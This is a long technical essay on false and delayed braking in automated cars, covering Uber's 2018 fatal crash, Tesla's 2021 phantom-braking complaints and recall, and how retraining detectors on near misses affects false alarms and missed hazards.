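Errors caused by a shadow are not independent, because a patch of road that looks like a car in one frame usually looks much the same in the next. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a car in 95 percent of frames, the chance of five mistakes in a row is 77 percent. Requiring ten frames instead of five only reduces this to 60 percent, and it delays braking for every real obstacle by another half second.

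A braking delay does no harm if the car still has room to stop afterwards. If a car travelling at speed v has just enough room to stop with deceleration a, a delay of t seconds makes it hit the obstacle at √(2avt), provided it starts braking before it gets there. The first tenth of a second adds more to the impact speed than any later tenth. At 45 mph and 7 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 12 mph after a delay of a tenth of a second, 26 mph after half a second, and 37 mph after a full second.

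It therefore makes sense to require long confirmation for distant objects and very little for close ones. Uber's pause did the opposite, since it applied only when it was too late for ordinary braking. Templeton argued in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018) that a car gets few false positives when it is very close to an object, and should then be allowed to brake hard. This is plausible for sensor noise, which tends to clear up at short range, but less so for the mirror reflections that made the Kia stop abruptly partway through its turn.

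A persistence check also depends on what the software counts as the same object. Uber's sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than four seconds when the pause began, but the software had discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her. It therefore treated her as a bicycle that had suddenly appeared in front of the car. Templeton observed that this had many of the hallmarks of a false positive, the kind of error that the pause was designed to catch.

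### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had phased out action suppression, after first shortening the pause and checking the effect. The car would now brake hard even if braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay on.

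Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. If so, the pause may have been unnecessary, at least at speeds up to 25 mph, the only ones the claim covers. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the slower car can wait until an object is much closer, when its sensors have a clearer view. Uber improved the path prediction at the same time, which may have prevented false alarms that the pause would previously have caught and so moved Uber to a better trade-off curve as well as to a different point on it.

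Uber also ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. A deceleration of about 2.3 m/s² would have stopped the car within 88 metres. Uber ran this test itself on a case that its engineers had studied closely, so the result shows that they had fixed this failure but is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

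### Braking gently when in doubt

Instead of withholding the brakes until it is sure, a car can brake gently for a doubtful object, as the blended plans of Taş and Stiller allow. If p is the probability that the object exists, their planner gives these weights to ignoring it and yielding to it:

weight for ignoring = (1 − p) × TN + p × FP

weight for yielding = p × TP + (1 − p) × FN

TP, FP, TN and FN are the detector's probabilities of a true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. With an accurate detector, the weights are close to 1 − p and p. The planner multiplies each plan's cost by its weight and looks for the motion with the lowest total. Both plans must begin with the same short stretch of driving, the only part the car carries out before it replans with new sensor data.

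Suppose p is 0.3, and the detector has a TP of 0.95, an FP of 0.01, a TN of 0.99 and an FN of 0.05. The weights are 0.70 for ignoring the object and 0.32 for yielding to it. If yielding requires braking at 4 m/s², ignoring requires no braking, and the penalty for departing from either plan grows with the square of the difference, the best compromise is to brake at 4 × 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.70), or about 1.3 m/s². The actual planner has many more penalty terms, but in this simplified version the car brakes mildly for a doubtful object and harder as the evidence for it increases.

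Braking this gently in Tempe, at 1.3 m/s² from 4.2 seconds before impact, would have slowed the car to about 35 mph by the time it was 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping from there would have required a deceleration of 5.6 m/s² instead of 8.4. That is below Uber's deceleration limit, though the car would still have needed the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted later.

In Herzberg's case, however, the uncertainty should have been about where she was going rather than whether she was there. Taş and Stiller treat these as separate kinds of uncertainty, and their earlier work used the same blending for road users whose intentions were unclear. Uber's software could have given some weight to the possibility that the object in the left lane would keep moving to the right, but it would have needed the tracking history that it kept discarding.

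Gentle braking also has limits as a remedy for phantom braking. Taş and Stiller's planner blends the two plans only while the car has room to stop, so a phantom close ahead can still cause a full stop. The planner also needs realistic probabilities, because if a detector gives a sharp-edged shadow a 98 percent chance of being a car, the planner will brake almost as firmly as it would for a real one. Even mild braking, at 1.3 m/s² for three seconds, takes almost 9 mph off the car's speed, only a little less than the slowdowns that Tesla owners typically reported.

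## Tesla's software updates of autumn 2021

Uber's developers held back braking to avoid false alarms, and their car failed to brake for a person. A change meant to stop cars from missing real hazards could instead make them brake for nothing. Tesla's update of late September 2021, intended to help its cars recognise emergency vehicles better, may have done this, though the evidence is weak. In November, NHTSA received at least ten times as many phantom-braking complaints as in any month that summer, but a faulty software release, the removal of radar and a burst of news coverage came within the same few months.

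### The emergency-vehicle update

On 13 August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21-020, into Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It had identified 11 such crashes since January 2018, which injured 17 people and killed one. In every case, Autopilot or adaptive cruise control was on as the Tesla approached. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

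The best public description of Tesla's September update is in a letter of 12 October from NHTSA (2021), which called it the "Emergency Light Detection Update". The software scanned for flashing emergency lights in low light. If it detected them while Autopilot was on, it alerted the driver and changed the car's speed. NHTSA asked which incidents had prompted the update, which models had received it, and whether it would have changed the outcome of the crashes under investigation.

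The agency also asked why Tesla had not filed a recall. US law requires a manufacturer that fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update to file a recall within five working days of learning of the defect. Morris (2021) described the letter in Fortune as a sign of escalating tension between Tesla and the regulator. InsideEVs' *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* reports that Tesla requested confidentiality for a response it had sent in the same investigation by 22 October, which makes the company's side harder to establish.

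### Recall 21V-846

Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla released software version 2021.36.5.2 to owners testing an early version of Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver-assistance software. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains the cause.

The software runs on two chips, and one of them stays in a low-power state while the parked car is in Sentry Mode (which watches for intruders) or Summon Standby Mode (which keeps the car ready for its owner to call it). The new version introduced a communication fault between the chips when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran less consistently. They could produce negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false warnings and emergency braking.

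Tesla does not explain how irregular running produced a negative speed, but a timing error could have caused it. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 20 metres a second is 30 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The gap shrinks by 5 metres a second, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the network misses some frames and compares two images taken half a second apart, the gap has shrunk by 2.5 metres. If the software then divides that distance by a tenth of a second instead of half a second, it calculates a closing speed of 25 metres a second. The car ahead would appear to be reversing towards the Tesla at 5 metres a second, and the calculated time to collision would fall to 1.2 seconds.

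The recalled software detected real vehicles but misjudged their speeds because of a communication fault between the chips running its networks, not because the networks had been retrained. Version 2021.36.5.3 fixed the fault. In its filing, Tesla mentioned no change to what the networks had learned. The recall is therefore not evidence that training cars to detect more hazards makes them brake unnecessarily.

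Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably by Sunday evening. In the meantime, the company cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On others, it restored an earlier version or switched off collision warnings and AEB. Switching off AEB prevented both false emergency stops and justified ones.

Tesla began sending out the corrected version on Monday 25 October and decided the next day to file a recall. When Tesla filed it on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the corrected software or a later version. In an amended filing in December, Tesla raised the total to 11,728 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars and stated that all had received the fix by 12 November. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. As of 27 October it had received 39 reports from owners, about one for every 300 cars, all on 24 and 25 October.

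### The monthly counts

The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022) analysed complaints in NHTSA's public database. *NHTSA Reviewing Tesla Phantom Braking After Complaint Count Spikes* (Gilboy, 2022) gives the monthly figures from that analysis, but only an upper limit for the months before October.

| Month | Phantom-braking complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| April to September 2021 | no more than 5 in any month |
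| October 2021 | 13 |
| November 2021 | 51 |
| December 2021 | 32 |
| January 2022 | 24 |

The last three months brought 107 complaints, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. Excluding October's 13, there were 21 complaints in 21 months, an average of one a month. Gilboy writes that January's figure was still nearly five times the earlier rate, but this compares it with the busiest of the earlier months. January's figure was 24 times the average.

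The Post's figures include some older cars, but NHTSA, which counted only 2021 and 2022 models, also dated the start of the trend to November. It had received 99 complaints by the end of the year.

The number of complaints is the product of three quantities:

complaints = cars on the road × slowdowns per car × share of slowdowns that owners report

A software change or the loss of radar could increase the number of slowdowns per car, while publicity increases the share that owners report. If slowdowns doubled and owners became five times as likely to report each one, complaints would rise tenfold.

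### Four explanations for the November rise

| Possible cause | When complaints should rise | Which cars should be affected | What owners should describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-vehicle update | from late September | cars that received it, with or without radar | slowing near flashing lights, or lights that look similar, mostly after dark |
| Another software change | as the new version spreads | cars running that version | depends on the change |
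| Loss of radar | gradually from May, as new cars reach owners | cars without radar | errors that radar could have caught, such as braking for shadows |
| Publicity | within days of the news | any car that already had the problem | slowdowns from before the news as well as after it |

The timing of the complaints only loosely matches the release of the emergency-vehicle update. Complaints to NHTSA rose from five to 13 in October, but the large jump came more than a month after the release. Version 2021.36.5.2 also caused false braking for part of October. If eight of the 39 owners who reported this to Tesla had also complained to NHTSA, they would account for that month's increase.

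The slowdowns that owners described fit the update even less well. The update was meant to detect flashing lights in low light, but many of the complaints in NHTSA's investigation mentioned sunshine and shadows, and one owner's car slowed from 50 mph almost to a stop at around noon. Owners often told The Washington Post or NHTSA about oncoming trucks on two-lane highways, and a driver in San Francisco said his Model Y had slowed from 25 to 15 mph for a plastic bag. The update also changed the car's speed only when Autopilot was on, but some owners reported phantom braking with it off.

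This does not rule out the update as a cause. If Tesla added flashing-light detection by retraining a network that also detected trucks and other objects, the network's responses to those objects could have changed too, even in daylight. A separate detector for flashing lights would have had little effect on a sunny road, but no public evidence shows which method Tesla used. WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*, which reports the opening of the phantom-braking investigation, mentions the update but does not suggest that it caused the complaints.

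Gilboy suspected a different software change, probably version 2021.36.5.2, because complaints rose long after Tesla removed radar. The delay is a good reason to suspect software, but Tesla's filing makes this version an unlikely cause. Almost every affected car had the correction before November began. Not all 11,728 affected cars were 2021 or 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, but even if they had been, they would have made up less than 3 percent of the 416,000 cars NHTSA initially investigated.

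Another release may have been responsible. Phil Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that phantom braking happens when developers set the decision threshold badly. If Tesla lowered a threshold across its fleet, false stops could increase within weeks in cars with and without radar.

The loss of radar may explain why these cars were prone to slowdowns, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden rise in November. If Tesla delivered cars without radar at a steady rate from the beginning of May, the number in owners' hands would have grown by 44 percent between mid-September and mid-November, from four and a half months' worth of deliveries to six and a half. Complaints rose at least tenfold between those months. Some owners may have needed time to notice the problem or decide to complain, but the delay would have to be similar for many of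 them to produce such a sharp jump.

There is some evidence that cars without radar behaved worse. Ben Morris told the Post that phantom braking happened every day in his 2021 Model Y but very rarely in his 2017 Model X. Of the 22 complaints about the 2022 Model 3, which Tesla built after dropping radar, 20 concerned phantom braking. Morris's comparison is weak evidence because it comes from one owner and his two cars differed in more than their radar. A high share of complaints is also a poor measure of how often the cars braked. NHTSA's finding that some of Tesla's data aligned with the change to cameras is stronger evidence, but it does not explain the jump in November either.

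Publicity about the recall fits the timing of the complaints best. News of the recall came out around the beginning of November (Electrek, *Tesla ‘recalls’ 11,704 vehicles over automatic emergency braking issue, already done over-the-air*, 2021), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that owners began to complain in larger numbers days after the recall. An owner whose car had been slowing for shadows since the summer would have learned that NHTSA treated false braking as a safety defect, and could have complained even if the recall did not cover that car. Complaints fell in December and January, which may have been because interest in the recall was fading or because owners complained once and then stopped.

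The reaction to the Post's article of 2 February 2022 shows how strong this effect can be. NHTSA's complaint total rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February, an increase of 215. The Post had counted 24 in January, so roughly 190 must have arrived in the first 16 days of February, or about 12 a day, compared with fewer than one a day in January.

The complaint numbers that NHTSA published when it closed the investigation support this estimate. They have no dates, but if the agency numbers complaints about all makes in order of arrival, the gaps between the Tesla numbers show how common those complaints were. The 16 Tesla complaints after the 99th on the list are spread over about 1,500 numbers, so they make up roughly 1 percent of all complaints in that range. The next 199, up to the last one before the investigation opened, fall within fewer than 1,300 numbers and make up about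 15 percent. This abrupt change fits the publication of the Post's article much better than a gradual increase in the number of affected cars.

Tesla also released an update that February, but it was meant to reduce unexpected slowdowns, and no known change to the cars explains a fifteenfold rise in complaints within days. News coverage can therefore produce a larger increase in complaints than November's without any increase in phantom braking. The recall probably received less attention than the Post's article, so its effect on complaints may have been smaller. Electrek (2022) says it had published an earlier report on phantom braking that only a few other outlets picked up. That report already cited a clear increase in complaints, so it could have added to the rise but did not start it.

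Most likely, many cars were already slowing for no reason before November, perhaps because Tesla had replaced radar with new camera software, and the recall prompted more owners to report it. A software change that autumn may have added to the slowdowns. The emergency-vehicle update could have been that change, but its date is almost the only evidence linking it to the complaints.

### Data that would separate the causes

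Comparing the date of each slowdown with the date of the complaint would test the publicity explanation. If publicity caused most of the rise, many of the November complaints should describe slowdowns from earlier months. In its letter of May 2022, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for both dates, whether AEB had activated, and what target the system had detected. Many flashing lights among the targets would suggest that the emergency-vehicle update was responsible, while oncoming trucks or empty patches of road would suggest another cause.

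The cars' recordings would be better evidence than owners' reports, because news coverage also affects how many people contact Tesla. With enough recordings, Tesla could compare the number of false slowdowns per mile before and after the September update, in cars with and without radar. If the update alone caused the increase, the rate should rise by a similar amount in both groups. If the loss of radar caused the problem, the rate should be higher in cars without radar even before the update. A rise only in those cars would suggest that the update introduced errors that radar could correct. If publicity alone was responsible, the rate should not change in either group.

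Tesla sent the update only to certain models, so cars that did not receive it would provide another comparison. But the models may differ in other ways, and Tesla may have included unrelated changes in the same release. To isolate the effect of the emergency-light function, Tesla's engineers would need to switch off only that function.

Tesla could also run the August and November software on the same recordings of ordinary drives. These recordings should include shadow patterns, glare, oncoming traffic and large trucks, since NHTSA asked about the company's tests with them in its 2022 letter. Counting the scenes in which only the newer software ordered the car to brake would show whether the updates had introduced false stops, and what owners had read in the news could not affect the result. Tesla would also need recordings of real emergencies to find out how many missed detections the updates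 had removed.

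## What retraining on near misses does to a detector

Developers often retrain a detector after a car nearly hits something. They expect the retrained detector to miss fewer hazards, but it may also detect more hazards that are not there, depending on which examples they add, how they label and weight those examples, and what they test before release.

### From a near miss to a new release

Retraining usually starts with sensor data that a car saved from the seconds before a driver braked hard or a safety operator took over. Engineers look for the error, such as a confidence score of only 0.2 for a pedestrian in dark clothing. One clip is too little to train on, so they search the fleet's other recordings for similar scenes. Annotators draw boxes around the pedestrians, a training program adjusts the network's weights, and engineers test the new model before sending it to the cars.

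*AWML* (Tanaka, Thapa and colleagues, 2025) describes how TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, retrains its models. The company keeps a general base model and fine-tunes it for each type of vehicle by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. If a model has trouble in a particular place, engineers can release a temporary "band-aid" version, trained on labels from another model that is more accurate because it does not have to run in real time. Once people have labelled the problem scenes, the engineers train a permanent fix, starting again from the base model so that temporary fixes do not pile up.

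An average score can obscure how an update affected detection of each type of object. In one of TIER IV's results, fine-tuning a detector on data from buses raised its average score across five types of object from 64.5 to 65.4 out of 100. The score for buses rose from 86.6 to 90.4, but the score for pedestrians fell from 63.9 to 62.6, a drop small enough that it could be chance. These scores also combine false positives with missed detections, so they do not show which error became more common.

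### Why extra hazards raise the scores

Hazards are rare on the road but common in near-miss data. If 1 percent of the scenes a detector has to judge contain a hazard and developers oversample hazards tenfold, the training data has 10 hazards for every 99 harmless scenes, so hazards make up 9.2 percent of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) defines prior shift as a change in how common each class is, while each class's appearance stays the same.

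The effect on the scores follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of a hazard, the odds are p / (1 − p). For a scene x, where π is the share of scenes that contain hazards,

odds of a hazard given x = π / (1 − π) × P(x | hazard) / P(x | no hazard)

The last fraction compares how often hazards and harmless scenes look like x. Oversampling does not change it. But with k times as many hazards for the same number of harmless scenes, π / (1 − π) becomes k times as large, and so do the odds. A model that is perfectly calibrated to its training data therefore reports

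s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 10, a scene with a true probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) gets odds of 10 to 9 from the model. That is a probability of 0.53, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

| True probability of a hazard | Reported probability with k = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

To correct the score, developers divide the odds by k, which gives

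p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

This turns 0.53 back into 0.10. They could instead leave the scores alone and raise the threshold from 0.5 to k / (k + 1), which is 0.91 here. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment in terms of the share of positive cases in each dataset. There, k is the ratio of hazards to harmless scenes in the training data divided by the same ratio on the road. The ratio on the road is hard for a driving company to measure, and it differs between a motorway and a school street.

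Prior shift most affects borderline scenes, such as shadows and half-hidden people, which score near the threshold. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that correcting for this shift may make little difference when a model separates the classes well. A pedestrian in plain view scores above the threshold with or without the correction, and empty road scores below it.

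The formula raises every score but keeps the scores in the same order, so the detector stays on the same trade-off curve. At a threshold of 0.6, the invented detector found 85 percent of pedestrians, with false positives in 0.5 percent of harmless scenes. At 0.3, it found 95 percent, with false positives in 4 percent. If its scores were calibrated, oversampling hazards by a factor of 3.5 would make a threshold of 0.6 behave like the old 0.3. With the threshold still set at 0.6, the detector would find more pedestrians but produce eight times as many false positives.

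Most experiments on rebalancing, reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), come from medicine and other fields outside driving. In 2022, Goorbergh and colleagues rebalanced the data for a simple statistical model by repeating rare cases, discarding common ones or generating artificial rare cases. All three methods made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. None improved the trade-off curve, and moving the threshold gave the same balance of errors. A later study of 1,566 models built from health records also found overestimated risks and, in general, no better separation of the classes. Detectors differ from these models, but the arithmetic of prior shift is the same for any model that fits its training data well.

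Adding near misses to the training data also changes what the hazard class looks like as well as how often it appears, so the change is not a pure prior shift. Near misses over-represent people in dark clothing, people stepping out from behind vans and other cases that the old model handled poorly. Dividing the odds by k is therefore only an approximate correction.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) shows that the formula can fail when added examples change the appearance of a class. In a model trained with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial rare cases by blending real ones, the formula raised the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, from 0.090 to 0.096. Only adjusting the scores against real outcomes in separate data fixed them. Detectors trained on simulated near misses may need the same adjustment, since simulated near misses can also differ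 from real ones. For a car, this would mean collecting detections from ordinary drives and checking, for example, how many of those scored near 0.5 contained a hazard.

### Penalties, thresholds and labels

Developers can also increase the penalty for missing a hazard during training, without adding any data. Suppose they multiply it by w. For scenes whose true probability of a hazard is p, the average penalty for a score s is

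−wp ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The expected loss is lowest when s / (1 − s) = wp / (1 − p), where s is the detector's score, p is the true probability of a hazard, and w is the penalty weight on missed hazards. The weight therefore raises the odds by a factor of w, just as oversampling hazards by w would. The two effects multiply, so if one engineer oversamples near misses by ten and another triples the penalty, the odds rise thirtyfold. A scene with a true probability of 0.10 then scores 0.77, and any scene with a true probability above about 0.03 crosses a threshold of 0.5.

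A team alarmed by a near miss may also simply lower the threshold. In *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026) measured the effect of raising it. With almost no threshold, their detector found about 90 percent of roadwork barriers, but up to 6 percent of the detections in some classes were false. Raising the threshold to 0.75 for barriers and 0.7 for other objects nearly eliminated false positives, but the detector then found only about 75 percent of barriers. Most of the missed objects were far away, and the car would have had another chance to detect them as it got closer. Lowering the threshold again would add some early detections and bring the false ones back.

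Labelling has a less visible effect. An annotator who watches a near-miss clip knows that a pedestrian is about to step out, and may draw a box in frames that show only a dark patch beside a van. Suppose 1,000 training images contain similar dark patches, of which 100 are pedestrians and 900 are shadows. If annotators mark 200 of the shadows as pedestrians to be safe, a model that fits these labels gives such a patch a score of 0.30 instead of 0.10. Oversampling all 300 patches labelled as pedestrians by a factor of ten then raises the score to 0.81.

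Dividing the odds by k does not remove this error, because the labels are wrong. A test set labeled by the same cautious annotators would not reveal the error, since it would count the detector's false positives as correct. False boxes are relatively easy to find, because a reviewer can check one by looking inside it, whereas finding an unmarked pedestrian means searching the whole image. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found its false pedestrian boxes in KITTI during a search for unmarked pedestrians.

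Automatic labels carry a similar risk. If a labelling model marks a shadow as a pedestrian with high confidence, a temporary model trained on its output can learn the same mistake. TIER IV filters out low-confidence labels, but that would not remove this one.

### What a detector forgets

A network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Changing those weights to fit new examples can also change how the network responds to old ones, and if the new data contains no old examples, training does not penalize errors on them. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

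In *Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context*, Younes, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained an existing detector to recognize self-driving shuttles, using 3,120 images. They compared several ways to preserve its ability to detect 80 other types of object. The scores combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100 percent.

| Training method | Score on shuttles | Score on old objects |
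|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 0.0% | 63.7% |
| Shuttle images only | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Old and new images together | 47.6% | 60.2% |
| Penalty for changing weights important to old objects | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Old model's outputs used as extra training targets | 46.8% | 59.0% |
| Frozen copy of the old detection stage kept beside the new one | 47.3% | 62.6% |

The fall to zero may overstate how much the network forgot. If its new output stage had only a shuttle class, it could not label a pedestrian however well its earlier layers recognized one. Training on old and new images together worked as well for shuttles as training on shuttles alone, and it preserved most of the old performance. A company that keeps its earlier training data can therefore avoid much of the damage, but it must store and process that data.

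The method with the frozen copy also discards a shuttle detection if the old stage confidently detects something else in the same place. This should remove some false positives. In a car, it could also discard a correct detection of a hazard that the old stage mistakes for something else, and that mistake may be what led to the near miss.

Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) were more optimistic in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*. They taught a detector to recognize six kinds of fruit and found no loss on its old classes, even when they retrained many of its layers. They kept the old output stage and added a new one beside it. But the score on the old classes was exactly 36.7 percent at all three depths of retraining. Changing layers that feed the old output stage would probably change the score at least slightly, so the test may not have measured the effect of retraining, and the result is only weak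 evidence that a detector can be retrained without forgetting.

The usual test scores can also fail to show forgetting. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four types of detector for narrow tasks, then tested whether they still drew boxes around objects that the new tasks did not name. The detectors improved on the new tasks, but their coverage of the other objects fell by 5 to 63 percentage points when a box had to fit closely. One detector's coverage fell from 90 to 38 percent. With a looser fit, it fell only from 98 to 78 percent, while the detector's score for both finding and correctly naming the objects fell from 56 to 7.

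Two training recipes in the study gave the same accuracy on the new task but differed by 11 points in their coverage of other objects. Bui and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage without more training by averaging the old and new networks, giving the old one a weight of one quarter. This lowered the score on the new task by at most 2.5 points. De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto (2025) found in *Teach YOLO to Remember* that replaying stored images while also training on the old model's outputs can help too.

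These experiments all measured lost detections, and none counted false obstacles. Forgetting could still cause phantom braking, because what a detector has learned about harmless things is stored in the weights that retraining changes. If the new clips all show pedestrians at night, training might raise the score of any dark, upright shape. Without sunny roads in the data, nothing would penalize the detector for also raising the score of a shadow at noon. And if the detector still draws a box around a bag but can no longer classify it correctly, it may choose a more dangerous class.

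Some researchers hope vision-language models will distinguish a bag from a rock, but retraining can degrade these models too. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning them on driving data erodes the general knowledge that makes them useful, and provides 180,000 scenes for measuring the loss.

Incomplete labels tend to have the opposite effect, making the detector miss real objects. *Faster ILOD* (2020) describes images in which annotators have marked only the new type of object. A person standing next to a newly labelled horse has no box, so ordinary training treats the person as background. If annotators label only the dark-clothed pedestrian in a near-miss clip, training can treat the cyclist behind as background too.

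### New errors behind a lower error rate

A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still fail where the old one worked. For example, if engineers run both models on a million frames, the number of errors could fall from 20,000 to 15,000 even though the new model gets some frames wrong that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 975,000 | 5,000 |
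| Old model wrong | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The new model gets 5,000 frames wrong that the old model got right. These frames are called negative flips, and they make up half a percent of all frames but a third of the new model's errors.

The totals do not separate missed detections from false positives. Suppose the old model made 12,000 missed detections and 8,000 false positives. If retraining fixed 8,000 of the misses and 2,000 of the false positives, and all 5,000 new errors were false positives, misses would fall by two thirds, to 4,000, and false positives would rise by more than a third, to 11,000. The detector would make fewer errors overall, but drivers would notice more needless braking, some of it at bridges their cars had passed without trouble for months.

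Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" in *Positive-Congruent Training* and measured negative flips in networks that sort photographs into categories. They also tested a remedy called focal distillation, which adds a penalty when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's. The penalty is six times as large for images that the old model got right. All figures are percentages of the test images.

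| Update | Old errors | New errors | Negative flips | New errors with remedy | Negative flips with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again from scratch | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| Larger network | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 26.53 | 2.92 |
| Twice as many training images | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 24.77 | 2.85 |

Even retraining the same network on the same images produced negative flips in more than 6 percent of cases, because training starts from random weights and can reach a different solution. Doubling the data cut the error rate by about five percentage points, but about one in six of the remaining errors was new. Starting from the old model's weights did not prevent flips either. The remedy reduced them but lost some of the accuracy gain. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks cut the flips from retraining on the same images to 1.7 percent, but running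 16 networks in a car would take much more computing power.

These networks chose among 1,000 categories and had error rates far too high for a car, so the percentages do not apply to driving. For a car's detector too, though, a small change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many individual answers have changed. According to *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), two models that are right 90 and 91 percent of the time may differ on anywhere from 1 to 19 percent of cases.

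Negative flips also differ from forgetting, which is a net loss on old examples. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same net change. One turns one correct answer in ten into an error. The other does this to three in ten but corrects enough additional mistakes to offset the extra errors. An update can therefore introduce new false stops even if it causes no forgetting.

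### How retraining can reduce both errors

Oversampling and heavier penalties move a detector along its trade-off curve between missed hazards and false alarms. Retraining improves the curve only if it teaches the detector something about how hazards differ from harmless scenes. It can do this with hard negatives, which are examples that look like hazards but are labeled "none", such as a pedestrian-shaped shadow.

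The invented three-feature detector from the discussion of shadows calculated z = −4 + 3 × outline + 2 × edge contrast + 2 × texture and turned z into a score. A pedestrian in poor light, with a value of 0.5 on each feature, scores only 0.38, so the detector misses him at a threshold of 0.5. If developers retrain on near misses alone, training can easily fix this by raising the constant from −4 to −3. If they also include shadows labelled as harmless, training might instead arrive at z = −4 + outline + edge contrast + 8 × texture.

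| | Original | Near misses only | Near misses and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in good light | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian in poor light | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Pedestrian-shaped shadow | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With the shadows included, the detector finds both pedestrians and rejects the shadow. This works only because texture distinguishes people from shadows in the example. A person in plain black, with a sharp outline and no visible texture, would have the same three values as the shadow and so the same score of 0.12. Retraining could not separate the two without another feature, such as height measured by lidar.

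Wullrich and colleagues obtained this kind of improvement with a real detector. Their first version made many false detections. Background images, which contained no roadworks, made up 10 percent of its training images. They ran it on about 20 hours of recorded drives, reviewed the roughly 100,000 frames in which it had reported something, and found problems in more than 3,200. They added these frames as background images, which raised the background share above 60 percent. After retraining, false positives on the same test set fell by more than 80 percent and missed detections by 25 percent.

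The fall in missed detections is the more informative result. Adding so many harmless images shifts the prior in the opposite direction from adding near misses. By a simple count of images, the ratio of roadwork scenes to background scenes fell by a factor of about 13. If this had only lowered the detector's scores, it would have missed more roadworks. False alarms and missed detections both fell, so the detector must have become better at distinguishing roadworks from other things.

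The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers kept the test images out of training, but the background images in both sets came from the same recorded drives, so the detector may have learned the look of particular buildings and signs in Berlin. The gain could be smaller in another city. Training on hard negatives can also lower a detector's overall accuracy, as it did for the 2018 detector, even though its false positives fell.

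When developers collect scenes of pedestrians in dark clothing after a near miss, they could also search the fleet's recordings from the start for dark shapes that turned out to be harmless. For every scene with a pedestrian, they could add harmless examples labeled with the same care. They would still need to correct for prior shift, but the detector could no longer reduce its training penalty simply by scoring every dark shape higher.

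### Tests before release

A test made up only of near misses cannot detect phantom braking, because a car that brakes for everything would pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls passing a faulty system false acceptance and warns that easy scenes need strict pass criteria too. For phantom braking, the easy scenes are ordinary drives on which the car should not brake hard.

Engineers can replay recordings of old drives through both versions of the software and pick out the scenes in which only the new one triggers braking, so that reviewers have to check only those scenes. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) suggests two measures for comparing the versions. One is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which is 99.5 percent in the example with a million frames. The other is the share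 of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which is 67 percent. The second figure makes the 5,000 new errors much easier to notice.

A replay must cover a lot of driving to be informative. If the old software makes one false stop every 10,000 kilometres, then over that distance it will make about one and software twice as bad will make about two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over 200,000 kilometres, the counts would be about 20 and 40, and chance is much less likely to explain the gap. The recordings must also be new to the model, not part of its training data. Tanaka and colleagues describe an option where engineers first test a model in the usual way, then train the release version on all the data, including the test scenes. This uses all the scarce labels but leaves no labelled scenes for testing the version that goes into the cars.

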